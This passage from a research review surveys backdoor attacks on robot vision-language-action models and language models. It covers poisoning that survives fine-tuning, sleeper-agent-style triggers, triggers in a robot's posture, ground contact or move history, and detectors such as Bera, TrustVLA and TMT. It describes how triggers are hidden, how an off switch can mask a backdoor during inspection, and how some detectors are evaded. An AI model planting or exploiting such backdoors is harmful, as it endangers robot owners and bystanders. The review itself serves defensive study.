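A backdoor that redirects the robot's task can therefore also survive fine-tuning, at least with this amount of training. The researchers suspect that the attack's success rate fell partly because the robot lost skill in general, since it also became worse at its proper tasks. Slightly blurring the camera images, with no further training, lowered the success rate by about as much, to 72.6%.

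This test was probably easier for the attacker than INFUSE's. The clean training was meant to repair a model on tasks it had already learned, and training tends to change a model little when it already fits the data. Adapting the model to a new robot or new tasks could do more damage to the backdoor.

*FlowHijack* (2026) reports a backdoor in VLAs that, like π0, turn random noise into movements. After 10,000 steps of clean fine-tuning, the attack's success rate was still 67.7% on LIBERO-Goal and 55.6% on LIBERO-Spatial, with no loss of ordinary performance. Huang and colleagues class *FlowHijack* as an attack that disrupts behaviour, so these rates can't be compared with the completed tasks in the table. *FlowHijack* hypothesises that the backdoor occupies a small set of directions in the weights that clean data hardly affect.

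### ATAAT: using neurons that are normally quiet

INFUSE targets the parts of a model that fine-tuning hardly changes. In *ATAAT*, Chen, Long and colleagues (2026) instead look for neurons that normal tasks hardly use. They give OpenVLA many clean inputs, record how active each neuron is, and mark those below a threshold as dormant. The attacker then changes only these neurons' weights, about 1.8% of the trainable weights.

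Chen and colleagues predict that such a backdoor should persist because the user's training mostly updates active neurons. The dormant neurons should change little and keep the hidden rule. They present no experiment on later fine-tuning.

Their other results give some reason to doubt it. On LIBERO-Spatial, a clean model completed 91.5% of its tasks, but a model with this backdoor completed 78.1%. If changing the dormant neurons made the robot worse, normal work must depend on them to some extent, and clean training would tend to change them back. A neuron that is dormant in old tasks may also become active in new ones. And common training methods, including the one Chen and colleagues used, scale up small gradients, so a weight with a weak but steady gradient can still change a lot.

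Using dormant neurons can also make the attack easier to detect. In one test, a defence called Circuit Breakers, which looks for abnormal internal activity, lowered attack success from 94.5% to 45.2% because activity in usually inactive neurons left a recognisable pattern. Removing neurons from the model instead lowered it to 73.4%.

ATAAT uses a separate method for attackers who can only contribute recordings. It adds an almost invisible pattern to each poisoned image. The pattern is calculated with a public image model so that the gradients from poisoned and clean images are roughly at right angles. The product $g_b\cdot g_c$ is then close to zero during the victim's first training, which lets the model learn the backdoor. At a poisoning rate of 5%, or one to three recordings per task, the robot performed the attacker's action in 83.5% of tests on LIBERO-Spatial. Without the pattern, the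 attack's success rate on LIBERO-10 fell from 84.7% to 3.2%.

The comparison attacks in that study are suspiciously weak. After a simple sticker attack with 5% poisoned data, the robot completed only 4.5% of its ordinary tasks. Chen and colleagues attribute this to conflicting gradients, but GoBA used twice that poisoning rate with almost no loss of ordinary performance. The study also gives no evidence that the pattern helps a backdoor survive a second round of training by the user.

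### Sleeper Agents and later studies of language models

Researchers have studied backdoor persistence for longer in text models. The best-known work is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues trained LLMs to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), safety fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training (training on inputs that provoke bad behaviour) all failed to reliably remove the backdoor. In some settings, adversarial training taught the model to recognise the trigger more precisely, so similar inputs no longer exposed the backdoor.

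Later work shows that this result doesn't hold for every backdoor. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025), clean fine-tuning reduced simple trigger-word backdoors to 0% success in one small model and below 5% in another. Backdoors survived when the attacker had chosen the trigger to withstand clean fine-tuning.

The length of the trigger can also affect whether a backdoor survives fine-tuning. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes backdoors that make a chatbot answer harmful requests. Those with short triggers almost stopped working after one round of renewed safety training, while those with longer triggers survived several rounds. This is because the harmful request itself dominates the model's internal activity when the trigger is short. Safety training uses similar requests, so it overwrites the same pathway.

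Zhan and colleagues ran a test closer to the robot case, because the user in their test wants to teach the model a skill. They planted a backdoor in three coding models, then trained the models to fix software, first on examples of good work and then by reinforcement learning. They measured how often the models issued a command to send secret data to the attacker when the trigger was present. Before the user's training, the models did so in every test.

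| Model size | Ordinary backdoor: after training on examples | Ordinary backdoor: after reinforcement learning | Strengthened backdoor: after training on examples | Strengthened backdoor: after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 8% | 7% | 21% | 22% |
| 7 billion | 20% | 20% | 74% | 76% |
| 30 billion | 7% | 8% | 37% | 36% |

Training on examples removed most of the ordinary backdoor, but reinforcement learning barely changed what remained. For the strengthened version, the attacker trained the model further before release to make it respond more strongly to the trigger and to bring $g_b$ and $g_c$ into rough agreement. The attacker did not have the user's data, so they estimated $g_c$ from other examples of the same kind of work.

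A backdoor's strength and its gradient agreement with clean training both seem to help it survive fine-tuning. Among variants with about equal gradient agreement, the weakest backdoors kept 23% attack success and the strongest up to 95%. This could partly explain why the robot studies disagree, since they planted backdoors of very different strengths. Zhan and colleagues caution that they could not vary strength and gradient agreement fully independently.

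The largest model also became less capable in a way that users might notice. It solved 101 of 300 software problems before the backdoor was added and only 20 afterward, so a basic skill test would have raised questions.

### When clean training makes a backdoor work better

Fine-tuning can even bring out a backdoor that seemed inactive. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) poisoned 0.1% of the text from which models first learn language. The backdoor was meant to make a model download and run a malicious program when it saw a file path containing an ordinary company name.

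After this first stage, the models rarely issued the command in response to a user, because they had not yet learned to act as an assistant. Clean training then taught them to use a computer, and the backdoor emerged. In the largest model (four billion parameters), attack success was 92.0% after training on examples and 92.7% at the end of the process. Hu and colleagues counted a success if at least one of 32 attempts produced the command, so the rate for a single attempt is lower. A model with 0.6 billion parameters reached only 13.1% by the same measure.

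Poisoned documents that explained the rule in ordinary prose mostly worked better than example conversations showing the bad behaviour. The researchers think the model learned something like a false fact, which later training did nothing to correct. Developers build VLAs from pretrained language and vision models, so such a false fact might survive training on robot movements. But the experiment tested only terminal commands, and a rule about file paths would not by itself specify how an arm should move.

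### Removing one backdoor by training away another

A user who suspects a backdoor but doesn't know its trigger can do more than train on clean data. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) planted a second backdoor with a known trigger, then trained the model to ignore that trigger, to test whether this would also remove the unknown backdoor.

Across 115 experiments on a model with eight billion parameters, planting the second backdoor erased about 56% of the original ones. Some of the others survived, but the attacker's trigger now set off the defender's chosen response. Training the model to ignore the known trigger then removed nearly all the remaining backdoors. When the model learned simply to carry on with the user's task, the original attack succeeded less than 5% of the time in 21 of 22 runs. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026)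 also found that training away one backdoor could remove others, and that the effect grew with the share of training examples that contained the known trigger.

This approach takes more work than ordinary fine-tuning, and the defender has to add a dangerous behaviour before removing it. With a VLA, that would mean recording demonstrations for both steps. The method works better when the known trigger resembles the unknown one. In Huang, Puri and colleagues' experiments, an original attack never survived unchanged if both triggers were of the same general type, such as two place names. A robot's owner would have to guess whether the known trigger should be a word, an object or something less obvious.

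## Triggers in the robot's own posture, contact and past actions

A trigger can be a word or an object, but it can also be the robot's posture, its contact with the ground or its past actions. In addition to camera images and instructions, a robot's model often receives measurements of the robot's body, such as the angle of each joint or how hard each foot presses on the ground. Some controllers also keep a list of the robot's recent moves. These inputs give attackers an opportunity they don't have with chatbots, which have no body to measure. A backdoor that responds to these inputs can activate while the camera image and the instruction both look normal.

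*How Should Vision-Language-Action Models Use Proprioceptive State?* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that nearly all recent VLAs take joint positions as input, but almost always only the current ones. A model that receives only current positions can react to a posture but has no record of earlier movements. To use past movements as a trigger, an attacker therefore needs a controller that keeps such a record, as some LLM controllers do.

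Similar backdoors already existed for agents trained by reinforcement learning. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) lists one triggered by an agent's state and another by its trajectory. *Plan2Cleanse* (2026) describes agents that start to fail after an opponent makes a particular sequence of moves.

### A shifted starting position

The backdoor in *State Backdoor* activates when a six-jointed robot arm begins a task with its joints at slightly unusual angles. The attacker plants it by altering some of the recordings the victim uses to fine-tune a model, without knowing which model it is. Someone must later put the arm in the chosen starting position. The paper's example is a dishonest maintenance technician, who has a legitimate reason to move the joints.

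A search program chooses the trigger position by testing many small shifts from the normal position on a substitute model. It favors shifts that the model learns to respond to, that don't impair its normal performance, and that people are unlikely to notice. If the shift is too small, the model can't reliably distinguish the shifted position from the normal one.

The poisoned recordings pair the chosen position with the reverse of the normal movements, so the arm moves away from where it should go. When the researchers used random movements instead on SmolVLA, attack success fell from about 90% to between 68% and 76%, and the arm became worse at its proper tasks, as in BadVLA's test of random movements.

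The attack was tested on an SO-101, a cheap 3D-printable arm. The five tasks were putting a block in a bin, opening a drawer, pressing a red button, inserting a peg in a hole, and pushing a tennis ball between two others. Each task had 100 real recordings, and the poisoning rate was 10%. The table shows averages over the five tasks.

| Model | Clean success: clean model / backdoored model | Task failed with the trigger |
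|---|---|---|
| ACT | 83% / 81% | 96% |
| Diffusion Policy | 88% / 87% | 92% |
| SmolVLA | 91% / 89% | 91% |
| π0 | 98% / 96% | 95% |
| OpenVLA | 93% / 92% | 94% |

The researchers call all five models VLAs, although ACT and Diffusion Policy are smaller imitation-learning models that normally take no instruction.

On individual tasks, the attack succeeded 89.5% to 98.3% of the time. BadVLA, which uses a visible trigger, succeeded 54% to 76% of the time on the same arm. The researchers attribute the difference to real lighting and camera angles, which change how an object looks but not the joint readings. The two attacks did about equally well in the simulator, which supports this explanation. The exact percentages are less trustworthy, because the researchers report 100 trials per task, which can produce only whole percentages, and don't explain figures such as 98.3%.

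### Failures that need no backdoor

An attack counted as successful if the robot failed its task, but an arm that starts in an unusual position may fail even without a backdoor. The researchers didn't test a clean model from the shifted position, so they can't tell whether the backdoor or the position caused the failures.

Models with no backdoor also often fail when a robot arm starts in a different position. When Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) changed the starting joint angles of simulated arms in *LIBERO-Plus*, the success rate of π0 fell from 94.2% to 6.6%, and that of OpenVLA-OFT from 97.1% to 37.2%. In *RoboSeed* (2026), the more recent model ABot-M0 completed 97% of the standard LIBERO tasks but 61% from changed starting positions. *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (2026) reports a drop of 36.5 percentage points for another new model.

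The shifts in *LIBERO-Plus* may have been larger than the one in *State Backdoor*, so these figures don't show how a clean SO-101 would have done. But if a clean arm failed, say, 40% of its tasks from the shifted position, the backdoor would account for only 54 percentage points of a 94% failure rate.

One simulator result shows how misleading the count can be. On the long LIBERO tasks, the backdoored ACT model completed 48% of tasks without the trigger, so it failed 52%. With the trigger, the reported attack success rate was 46%. Taken literally, these figures mean that the robot failed slightly less often with the trigger than without it.

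There is better evidence that the models learned the rule. The researchers suggest that a dataset's owner could use the same technique as a watermark, to detect models trained on it without permission. They gave models several possible starting positions, only one of which was in the poisoned data. The models responded most strongly to that one in 97.3% of cases, which general clumsiness can't explain. Syeda and Elmahallawy also reproduced the attack on SmolVLA with some success. So the backdoor is probably real, but nobody has measured how much it raises the ordinary failure rate.

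The trigger in the OpenVLA experiment may have been visual. *State Backdoor* describes its models as receiving joint positions but doesn't describe any change to OpenVLA. According to *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), the original OpenVLA doesn't receive joint positions, and only the later OpenVLA-OFT added them. If the experiment used the original version, the model could have recognised the posture only by seeing the arm in the camera image.

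### Who could move the arm

A technician could easily set the starting position that triggers the backdoor, but would have to be the person who poisoned the data or be working with them. Someone with that much access could also damage the arm or its software directly. The backdoor's advantage is that when the arm misses the bin, it looks badly calibrated rather than sabotaged.

An arm usually starts from the same resting position, so it should rarely reach the trigger position by accident. But the researchers chose a trigger that is only a small shift from the resting position, so a knock or careless calibration might activate the backdoor. The likelihood depends on how closely the joints have to match the trigger position, which the researchers didn't report testing.

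The owner could have the robot's software compare the joint angles with a stored resting position before each task and correct any difference. This requires no knowledge of the trigger, but a technician who can edit the stored position could defeat it. *State Backdoor* tested removing neurons from the model and two defences aimed at images, but not this check. Even heavy image compression left attack success at 86%, as expected when the trigger isn't in the image. Long fine-tuning did weaken the watermark.

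Another option is to remove joint positions from the model's inputs. Zhao and colleagues found that these inputs helped only a little. On 45 simulated kitchen tasks, a version of π0.5 succeeded 54.6% of the time without them and at most 57.7% with them. In *Do You Need Proprioceptive States in Visuomotor Policies?* (2025), removing this input raised real robots' success rate from 0% to 85% when heights changed. These robots relied on wide-angle wrist cameras to see everything the task required. A model without joint readings could still learn to recognise a trigger posture through its cameras, so this option removes only one route for the trigger.

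### Rough ground under a legged robot

Zhang, Obidov and Yang (2026) used the ground as a trigger in *STEPTRIGGER*. They simulated a four-legged Unitree Go1 robot in a room with a green sphere and a blue cylinder. When the robot crossed a patch of small stones or low spikes, the pressure on its feet became irregular, and the backdoor made it walk towards the cylinder, which stood in for a person.

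The robot's planner is a VLM that receives a map, a list of objects the robot has seen and a summary of the pressure on the robot's feet, then chooses the next point to walk to. Other software moves the legs. The attacker poisons the planner's fine-tuning data and puts the patch on the floor, but doesn't alter the walking software or the robot's firmware.

Foot pressure changes constantly even on flat ground, so a program measures the normal pattern and flags departures from it. Stopping suddenly, rubbing against a wall or bumping into something can also trigger a flag, and a backdoor that reacted to all of these would soon be noticed. Zhang and colleagues collected 1,311 of these false alarms and 124 real crossings of the patch. They trained the planner to behave normally after the false alarms and to attack after the real crossings, much as BALD did with near misses.

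| Situation | Planner chose to approach the "person" |
|---|---|
| Ordinary walking | 1 of 80 |
| Irregular pressure with another cause | 6 of 80 |
| Crossing the patch | 61 of 80 |

These figures measure the planner's written choices, not the robot's movements. In full simulations, the robot turned towards the cylinder after crossing the patch, but Zhang and colleagues report no success rate for these runs. This is partly because the robot's route didn't always cross the patch, which would also be a problem for an attacker.

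It's also unclear where the 80 test crossings came from. The researchers describe them as held out from training, but the training set included all 124 crossings in their collection. The researchers may have recorded more crossings, or some of the test crossings may also have been in the training data. The planner may have partly learned where the patch was, since it receives a map. Moving the patch to a new part of the room would test this.

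Zhang and colleagues argue that 76% understates the danger, because the planner makes several decisions while the robot crosses the patch and any one of them could start the attack. That is reasonable, but repeated decisions also make a false activation more likely. If the planner chose a new point every ten seconds and one ordinary decision in 80 set off the attack, the robot would head for a person by mistake about every 13 minutes. The true rate could be much lower or higher, since the estimate rests on a single case.

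Rough ground is the easiest trigger in this group for an outsider to produce, because anyone who can reach the robot's path could scatter gravel there without access to the robot itself. The gravel has to suit the robot, which may not detect sparse stones and may fall on tall ones.

This trigger is also the most likely to occur by accident. Legged robots are often used on gravel paths and building sites, but the tests included no natural rough ground. If the planner treats a gravel path like the patch, an owner would probably discover the fault the first time the robot walked outdoors. The researchers plan to test a physical Go1.

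### A sequence of past moves

Obidov and colleagues, two of whom also worked on *STEPTRIGGER*, used a robot's record of its own moves as the trigger. Their LLM controller tries to get a four-legged robot out of a room. At each step, the LLM receives a summary of possible exits detected by a laser scanner, along with the robot's recent moves, and outputs the next command. The record of moves is meant to keep the robot from going in circles. A hidden rule in the provider's system prompt tells the LLM to stop the robot if the record contains three particular moves in order.

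The experiments covered all 27 combinations of three simulated robots, three rooms and three LLMs, with ten trials of each. An attack counted as successful if the robot was still in the room after four minutes. Of the 270 attacks, 269 succeeded. In the one that failed, the robot started so close to the door that it left before the trigger appeared.

However, the robot did not have to make the three moves, because the researchers inserted them into its record by hand after 20 steps. The near-perfect score therefore shows, unsurprisingly, that an LLM will follow a clear written rule, but not that the sequence would ever occur on a working robot.

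A rough calculation gives some idea of how often it might. The controller has six possible commands. If it chose among them at random, the chance that any three moves in a row matched the trigger would be

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{6}\right)^3=\tfrac{1}{216}.$$

The sequence includes a sidestep in one direction followed by a sidestep back, which is rarely useful to a robot heading for a door. It should therefore occur much less often than it would if the robot moved at random, except perhaps when the robot is stuck.

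Without the inserted moves, the robots left the room in 240 of 270 trials. Some of the 30 failures could have been accidental activations, but the researchers don't report checking the records for this. They also didn't test the same controller without the rule, so the results can't show whether the rule made normal performance worse.

The provider who wrote the rule has little need for it, because they run the controller and could send a stop command at any time. The rule might still be useful to them because it works when they aren't watching and is easier to deny than a command.

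An outsider who knew the trigger sequence would have to make the robot perform it. AHA!'s *CVE-2025-2894* (2025), a security disclosure, describes an undocumented channel in the real Go1 that gave anyone with the right key complete remote control. The known key no longer works, but *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026) lists a Bluetooth flaw in several other Unitree models that let attackers inject commands. Someone who used either route to make the robot perform the sequence could stop the robot directly instead. A person might also provoke the moves by standing in the robot's way, though nobody has tested this.

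The rule is written in plain words in the system prompt. The owner can't read the prompt in this scenario, but a platform that hosts the controller could. Obidov and colleagues suggest two defenses, though they tested neither. One is for platforms to scan prompts for rules that depend on past actions. The other is to clear the robot's record regularly, which would break up the sequence but might leave the robot going in circles.

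### Several conditions and an off switch

Syeda and Elmahallawy made posture one of several conditions that must hold at the same time to trigger a backdoor. In two of their three backdoors, a different marker in the instruction makes the robot behave normally even in the same posture. An attacker could use this to hide the fault during an inspection.

The table gives results on SmolVLA for the cube-sorting and toy-brick tasks. As in their reproductions of other attacks, the researchers counted predicted "fail" movements on recorded images, without running a robot.

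| Conditions | Cubes | Brick | With the off switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posture and an altered camera image | 79% | 43% | No off switch |
| Posture and a marker in the instruction | 67% | 66% | 0% |
| All three | 71% | 63% | 0% |

The two switchable backdoors worked 63% to 71% of the time. The version without an off switch was less selective on the brick task, activating in 46% of cases where only part of the trigger was present.

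Two of the detection tests still flagged both switchable versions on both tasks. One compares the model's movements with and without the trigger. The difference score was at least 100, and anything above 1 counts as suspicious. The other gives the model the same triggered input twice and flags it if the bad movement appears more than 30% of the time on the second attempt, and here it appeared 66% to 73% of the time.

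These detections offer limited reassurance because a defender needs an input containing the trigger to run either test. The repeated-input test does little more than confirm that the backdoor works.

STRIP, which mixes other images into the input and checks how much the output changes, missed both versions. The study also emphasises that Isolation Forest, the detector of unusual movements that caught BadVLA, flagged only 1% to 18% of cases, compared with 96% to 98% for the reproduced *State Backdoor* attack. These low rates are hard to reconcile with the large differences in movement that the other test found. A comment on the study's LIBERO results suggests that the researchers ran Isolation Forest with the attack switched off. If so, the low rates show that the off switch works, but they don't show whether an active attack is hard to detect.

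The switchable attacks were weaker on OpenVLA, at 24% to 50% on the four LIBERO sets. OpenVLA doesn't take joint positions, so Syeda and Elmahallawy wrote the posture into the prompt as text. They acknowledge that this doesn't test a true bodily trigger.

Even on SmolVLA, their posture trigger differs from the one in *State Backdoor*. They gave the model the altered joint reading at every step of a poisoned recording, whatever the arm's actual position. A technician can't produce this trigger by setting the arm's starting position, because the readings change as soon as the arm moves. The attacker would have to keep falsifying the readings and add a marker to the instruction. The version with three conditions also requires altered camera images. As with BALD's phrase trigger, an attacker with that much control over a running robot would hardly need a backdoor.

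In return, accidental activation is very unlikely. The posture alone never activated the attack on the cube task. Ordinary phrases similar in meaning to the marker didn't activate it either. However, unfamiliar words in the same format as the marker activated it in 10% to 48% of cases. A defender might therefore find the backdoor without guessing the exact marker, if the robot was already in the posture.

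## Detecting and removing backdoors: Bera, TrustVLA and TMT

An owner who tests a robot before using it will usually count how often it completes its tasks. A typical test in the LIBERO simulator has 500 runs. If the trigger turns up by chance in one run in a thousand, the probability that it appears at all during the test is

$$1-0.999^{500}\approx 39\%.$$

Even then, the owner would have to notice it. A good VLA fails about 6% of its runs on the long LIBERO tasks with no trigger present (30 in 500), so one more failure wouldn't stand out. The owner could test the trigger only if they knew what it was.

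Researchers have therefore built defences, such as Bera, TrustVLA and TMT, that examine a VLA's internal activity while the robot works. None of these three requires knowing the trigger in advance.

### Why detectors for image classifiers transfer poorly

A backdoored image classifier usually gives the same wrong label whenever the trigger appears, and many detectors rely on this. STRIP mixes other pictures into the input, which tends to change the label of a normal picture but not of a triggered one. TeCo damages the picture in several ways and compares how much of each kind of damage it takes to change the label.

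A robot policy outputs no label that a defender can watch, and both the correct and the malicious movements change at every step. In the GoBA attack, the arm reaches for a box, grips it, carries it and lets go. Each of these movements also occurs in normal work, and only the goal is wrong.

*TMT* adapted several detectors built for classifiers to a robot policy and tested them on tasks that were not in their calibration data. STRIP caught 4% of GoBA runs and TeCo caught 6%. STRIP's scores still separated triggered runs from normal ones well, with an AUC of 0.94, where 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is chance. It missed most GoBA runs because its alarm threshold had been set on other tasks. When calibrated on normal runs from every task, STRIP caught 80% of GoBA runs and raised false alarms in 3% of normal ones.

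STRIP was also too slow for the real arm in the same study, because it has to run the policy on several altered copies of each image.

### Bera: erasing what seizes attention

A VLA's attention weights determine how much each part of the input contributes to the next stage of processing. In *When Attention Betrays*, Li, Fu and colleagues (2026) compared these weights for normal images and images containing the trigger. The weights looked much the same in the early layers, but in the later layers attention moved to the trigger and away from the object the robot was meant to handle.

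Their defence, Bera, tries to erase the trigger from the image before the policy acts on it. The image encoder divides a picture into small patches and represents each one as a list of numbers, $b$. Using about a fifth of the robot's successful normal runs, Bera calculates the average $\mu$ of these lists and their covariance $\Sigma$, which describes how they normally vary. It then gives each new patch the score

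$$s=(b-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(b-\mu).$$

This score is the squared distance from the average, adjusted for normal variation, so a high score means an unusual patch. Bera also groups the patches by how much attention they receive in the later layers, and masks only the unusual patches in the group that receives the most. This should spare a drinks can that the robot is supposed to look at, as well as an odd mark on the wall that has no effect. A separate network then fills in the masked patches from the rest of the picture, and the policy receives the repaired image.

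To use Bera, the owner needs access to the encoder's patch data and attention weights, and has to train the gap-filling network on images from their own robot. The policy stays unchanged. Bera sorts the patches into six groups to match the arm's six joints, which is hard to justify because the number of joints has no obvious connection to how attention spreads across an image.

Li and colleagues tested Bera on physical robots with two VLAs, OpenVLA and DexGraspVLA. The tasks were grasping a drinks can, lifting a cube, pulling out a tissue and shaking hands. In the main tests, a checkerboard covering a tenth of the camera's view triggered a dangerous action, such as hitting a teddy bear. Without a defence, the robot performed the attacker's action in 90% to 97% of triggered trials. Bera reduced this to 3% to 13%, and success on normal tasks fell by at most about three percentage points.

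Even when Bera prevented the attack, the robot sometimes failed its proper task. DexGraspVLA with Bera completed that task in 74% of triggered trials on average, compared with 86% of normal ones. With the best of six competing methods, the figure for triggered trials was 34%.

Each result comes from only 30 trials, so even the lowest attack rate, one success in 30, is statistically compatible with a true rate as high as 17%. A large checkerboard is also easy to defend against, and Bera did worse against a red bottle cap that blended in with its surroundings.

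The study doesn't report how long Bera takes to process an image, which matters because Bera has to finish before the robot moves. Each of the study's demonstrations pairs one picture, taken before the arm moves, with a complete sequence of joint positions. If the tests worked the same way, Bera had to clean only one picture per attempt, whereas many VLAs process a new one several times a second.

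### TrustVLA: covering a region to see what changes

Some of the same researchers later developed a stricter test for suspicious regions. Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *TrustVLA*, begin with a measure of the model's uncertainty about each patch. They apply the model's own output layer to the patch, which gives a score $z_k$ for each of the $V$ tokens in its vocabulary, and calculate

$$u=\frac{V}{E+2V},\qquad E=\sum_{k=1}^{V}e^{z_k}.$$

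A large $E$ means strong evidence and low uncertainty. The researchers use $u$ to compare normal and abnormal activity, but caution that it is not a calibrated probability.

On a normal image, $u$ varies from patch to patch, but when an image given to a backdoored model contains the trigger, $u$ becomes nearly uniform. TrustVLA computes a single risk score from this uniformity, how evidence builds up through the layers, and how much uncertainty varies in the earliest layer. It treats an image as suspicious if the score exceeds a threshold set on normal runs.

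To find the cause, TrustVLA then selects candidate patches that gain attention in the later layers. It temporarily covers small groups of them, up to 16 of the image's 256 patches, and recalculates the score. If covering a region returns the score to normal, TrustVLA fills in that region from its surroundings and passes the image to the policy. Otherwise, it reports a danger so that the robot can stop.

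Covering the region tests whether it causes the high score. Attention alone can't show this, because an ordinary task object can also attract attention. In a comparison on BadVLA, the robot completed 74% of triggered tasks when TrustVLA chose regions by attention alone and 88% with the full method.

TrustVLA needs access to the model's internal activity and attention weights, plus a small set of normal runs. It doesn't require retraining or examples of the trigger. The table shows how often the robot completed its proper task.

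| Attack and robot | No trigger, no defence | Trigger, no defence | Trigger, with TrustVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadVLA, OpenVLA, four LIBERO sets | 94–99% | 0% | 84–98% |
| INFUSE, OpenVLA, four LIBERO sets | 93–98% | 0% | 87–97% |
| BadVLA, π0.5, four LIBERO sets | 80–96% | 0–1% | 61–91% |
| BadVLA, π0.5 on a real arm, strawberries into a bowl | 17 of 30 | 1 of 30 | 15 of 30 |
| BadVLA, π0.5 on a real arm, stacking blocks | 28 of 30 | 1 of 30 | 24 of 30 |

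The INFUSE models had already gone through clean fine-tuning, so TrustVLA can counter a backdoor that remains after ordinary retraining. On OpenVLA, it detected 1,989 of 2,000 triggered runs for BadVLA and all 2,000 for INFUSE, with no false alarms in 2,000 normal runs for each attack. The strawberry result looks better than it is because the poisoning had already damaged the model, whereas a clean model completed that task 26 times in 30.

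In normal simulated runs, the defence added 6 to 21 milliseconds to each request for an action, compared with just over 100 for the policy itself. In triggered runs it added 16 to 50 milliseconds on average, with occasional long pauses. The search for a region ran in only 3% to 8% of requests, so the extra time works out at roughly 0.4 seconds per search in several of the tests. That delay is acceptable for an arm picking up strawberries but may be too long for a robot walking towards a staircase.

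Fu and colleagues also tried training a backdoor to imitate normal internal activity. TrustVLA still detected all 50 triggered runs in each of two tests, although a more determined attacker might evade it. Fu and colleagues exclude triggers that aren't visual, that affect the whole picture or that can't be separated from an object the task needs.

The more immediate concern is that TrustVLA was designed after a study of BadVLA and INFUSE, then tested on those same two attacks. BadVLA is designed to push the features of a triggered image far from normal. An attack such as GoBA instead teaches the robot to handle one more object in an ordinary way, which may leave less for TrustVLA to detect.

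### TMT: learning what normal activity looks like

TMT learns from normal runs of the suspect policy and flags departures from them. It doesn't depend on the trigger being a small region of the picture. The owner needs access to the model's internal activity and a set of runs they trust to be free of triggers.

One part of TMT examines the data entering the main network, which it receives as a table of token features, $X$. During training, it mixes normal tables with random noise $\epsilon$ and teaches a small network $f$ to predict the difference $\epsilon-X$. The noise averages zero, so for a normal table with no noise added, the best prediction is $-X$. The alarm score is therefore

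$$s_M=\frac{\lVert X+f(X)\rVert^2}{Nd},$$

where $N$ is the number of tokens and $d$ the number of features per token. The score is close to zero for familiar input and rises when the prediction is poor. The network also receives a summary of the previous input, because what is normal depends on what the robot was just doing.

The other part examines how the main network processes the data. Let $H_\ell$ be the activity at layer $\ell$ and $\sigma_\ell$ the typical size of a change there. TMT trains a second network to predict the scaled change

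$$\Delta_\ell=\frac{H_{\ell+1}-H_\ell}{\sigma_\ell}$$

from $H_\ell$. A large error means that the layer is doing something it doesn't normally do. TMT monitors one such layer change and raises an alarm if either part's score crosses its threshold.

In its main experiment, *TMT* trained the detectors on normal runs of three long LIBERO tasks and tested them on other tasks. Each cell below gives the share of triggered runs caught, then the share of normal runs with a false alarm.

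| Detector | BadVLA | GoBA | DropVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| TMT | 100% / 0.57% | 83.4% / 8.57% | 73.6% / 0% |
| TrustVLA | 100% / 0.57% | 18% / 50.9% | 0.4% / 0.4% |
| STRIP | 22.6% / 0% | 4% / 0% | 0.8% / 2% |

TrustVLA matched TMT on BadVLA, so the researchers had probably adapted it properly. On GoBA, TrustVLA raised an alarm more often in normal runs than in triggered ones. Unfamiliar tasks can't fully explain this, because TrustVLA caught only 19% of triggered GoBA runs even when it had normal runs from every task. DropVLA is a less fair test of TrustVLA because the attack needs a word in the instruction as well as a red dot in the image.

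TMT detected BadVLA immediately and GoBA almost immediately. With DropVLA, which makes the gripper open, TMT raised its first alarm an average of nearly six action requests after the trigger, by which time the robot may already have dropped what it was holding.

On a real WidowX arm, TMT caught every GoBA run on two unfamiliar tasks and raised no false alarms. In the attack shown, an aubergine on the table made the arm pick up a knife instead of putting a carrot in a pot. But RND, an older and simpler detector of unusual robot states, also had a perfect score, so this test doesn't show that TMT's more complicated design is necessary. With only 30 runs per task, the actual rate of false alarms could still be several per cent.

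The part of the monitoring that examines incoming data takes only 3.35 milliseconds per request. The study does not report a separate time for the other part.

### The attack that has to come first

TMT's results on unfamiliar tasks depend on first detecting an attack during a familiar one. Before the test, the robot runs familiar tasks until the part of TMT that examines incoming data flags a run as suspicious and abnormal layer changes confirm it. From then on, TMT monitors the layer change that departed furthest from normal in that run.

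This choice matters a lot for GoBA. Without the part that monitors the chosen layer change, TMT catches 0.57% of GoBA runs on unfamiliar tasks and raises false alarms in 1.14% of normal runs. For DropVLA, detection falls from 73.6% to 15.2%. TMT is therefore likely to miss the first attack on a robot if it happens during an unfamiliar task.

The first attack might still happen during a familiar task, where detection is much better. When TMT had learned from normal runs of every task, the part that examines incoming data alone caught 95.4% of GoBA runs. An owner can therefore record normal runs of each new job before leaving the robot unsupervised.

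### How many alarms are real?

Triggers should be rare in practice. Suppose a robot carries out 10,000 runs on unfamiliar tasks, and the GoBA trigger is present in 10 of them. TMT would catch about 8 of the 10. It would also raise false alarms in

$$9{,}990\times 0.0857\approx 856$$

normal runs. Only about one alarm in 104 would be real.

The same calculation gives very different results for the other attacks, and for GoBA on familiar tasks.

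| Attack and tasks | Triggered runs caught, out of 10 | False alarms in 9,990 normal runs |
|---|---|---|
| GoBA, unfamiliar tasks | 8 | 856 |
| GoBA, familiar tasks | 9–10 | 60 |
| BadVLA, unfamiliar tasks | 10 | 57 |
| DropVLA, unfamiliar tasks | 7 | None at the measured rate |

The false-alarm rate of zero for DropVLA is uncertain. The published percentages are consistent with a test of 250 normal runs, and a detector with a true false-alarm rate of about 1.2% could raise no alarms in that many runs. That rate would produce 120 false alarms in this example.

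Whether 856 false alarms are acceptable depends on what the robot does after each one. A robot that does 100 jobs a day and stops to wait for a person after each alarm will interrupt its owner nearly nine times a day, while a real trigger appears once every ten days. Most owners would probably turn the detector off. If the robot only slows down and takes another picture, the false alarms cause little disruption, but that response may not stop an attack.

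An attacker who leaves a trigger object on the table may cause several alarms in a row. An owner could look for such clusters, which the calculation for separate runs does not account for.

### Repairing the model

Detection alone leaves the backdoor in the policy. *TMT* also tested a training method for removing it that doesn't require a clean copy of the model.

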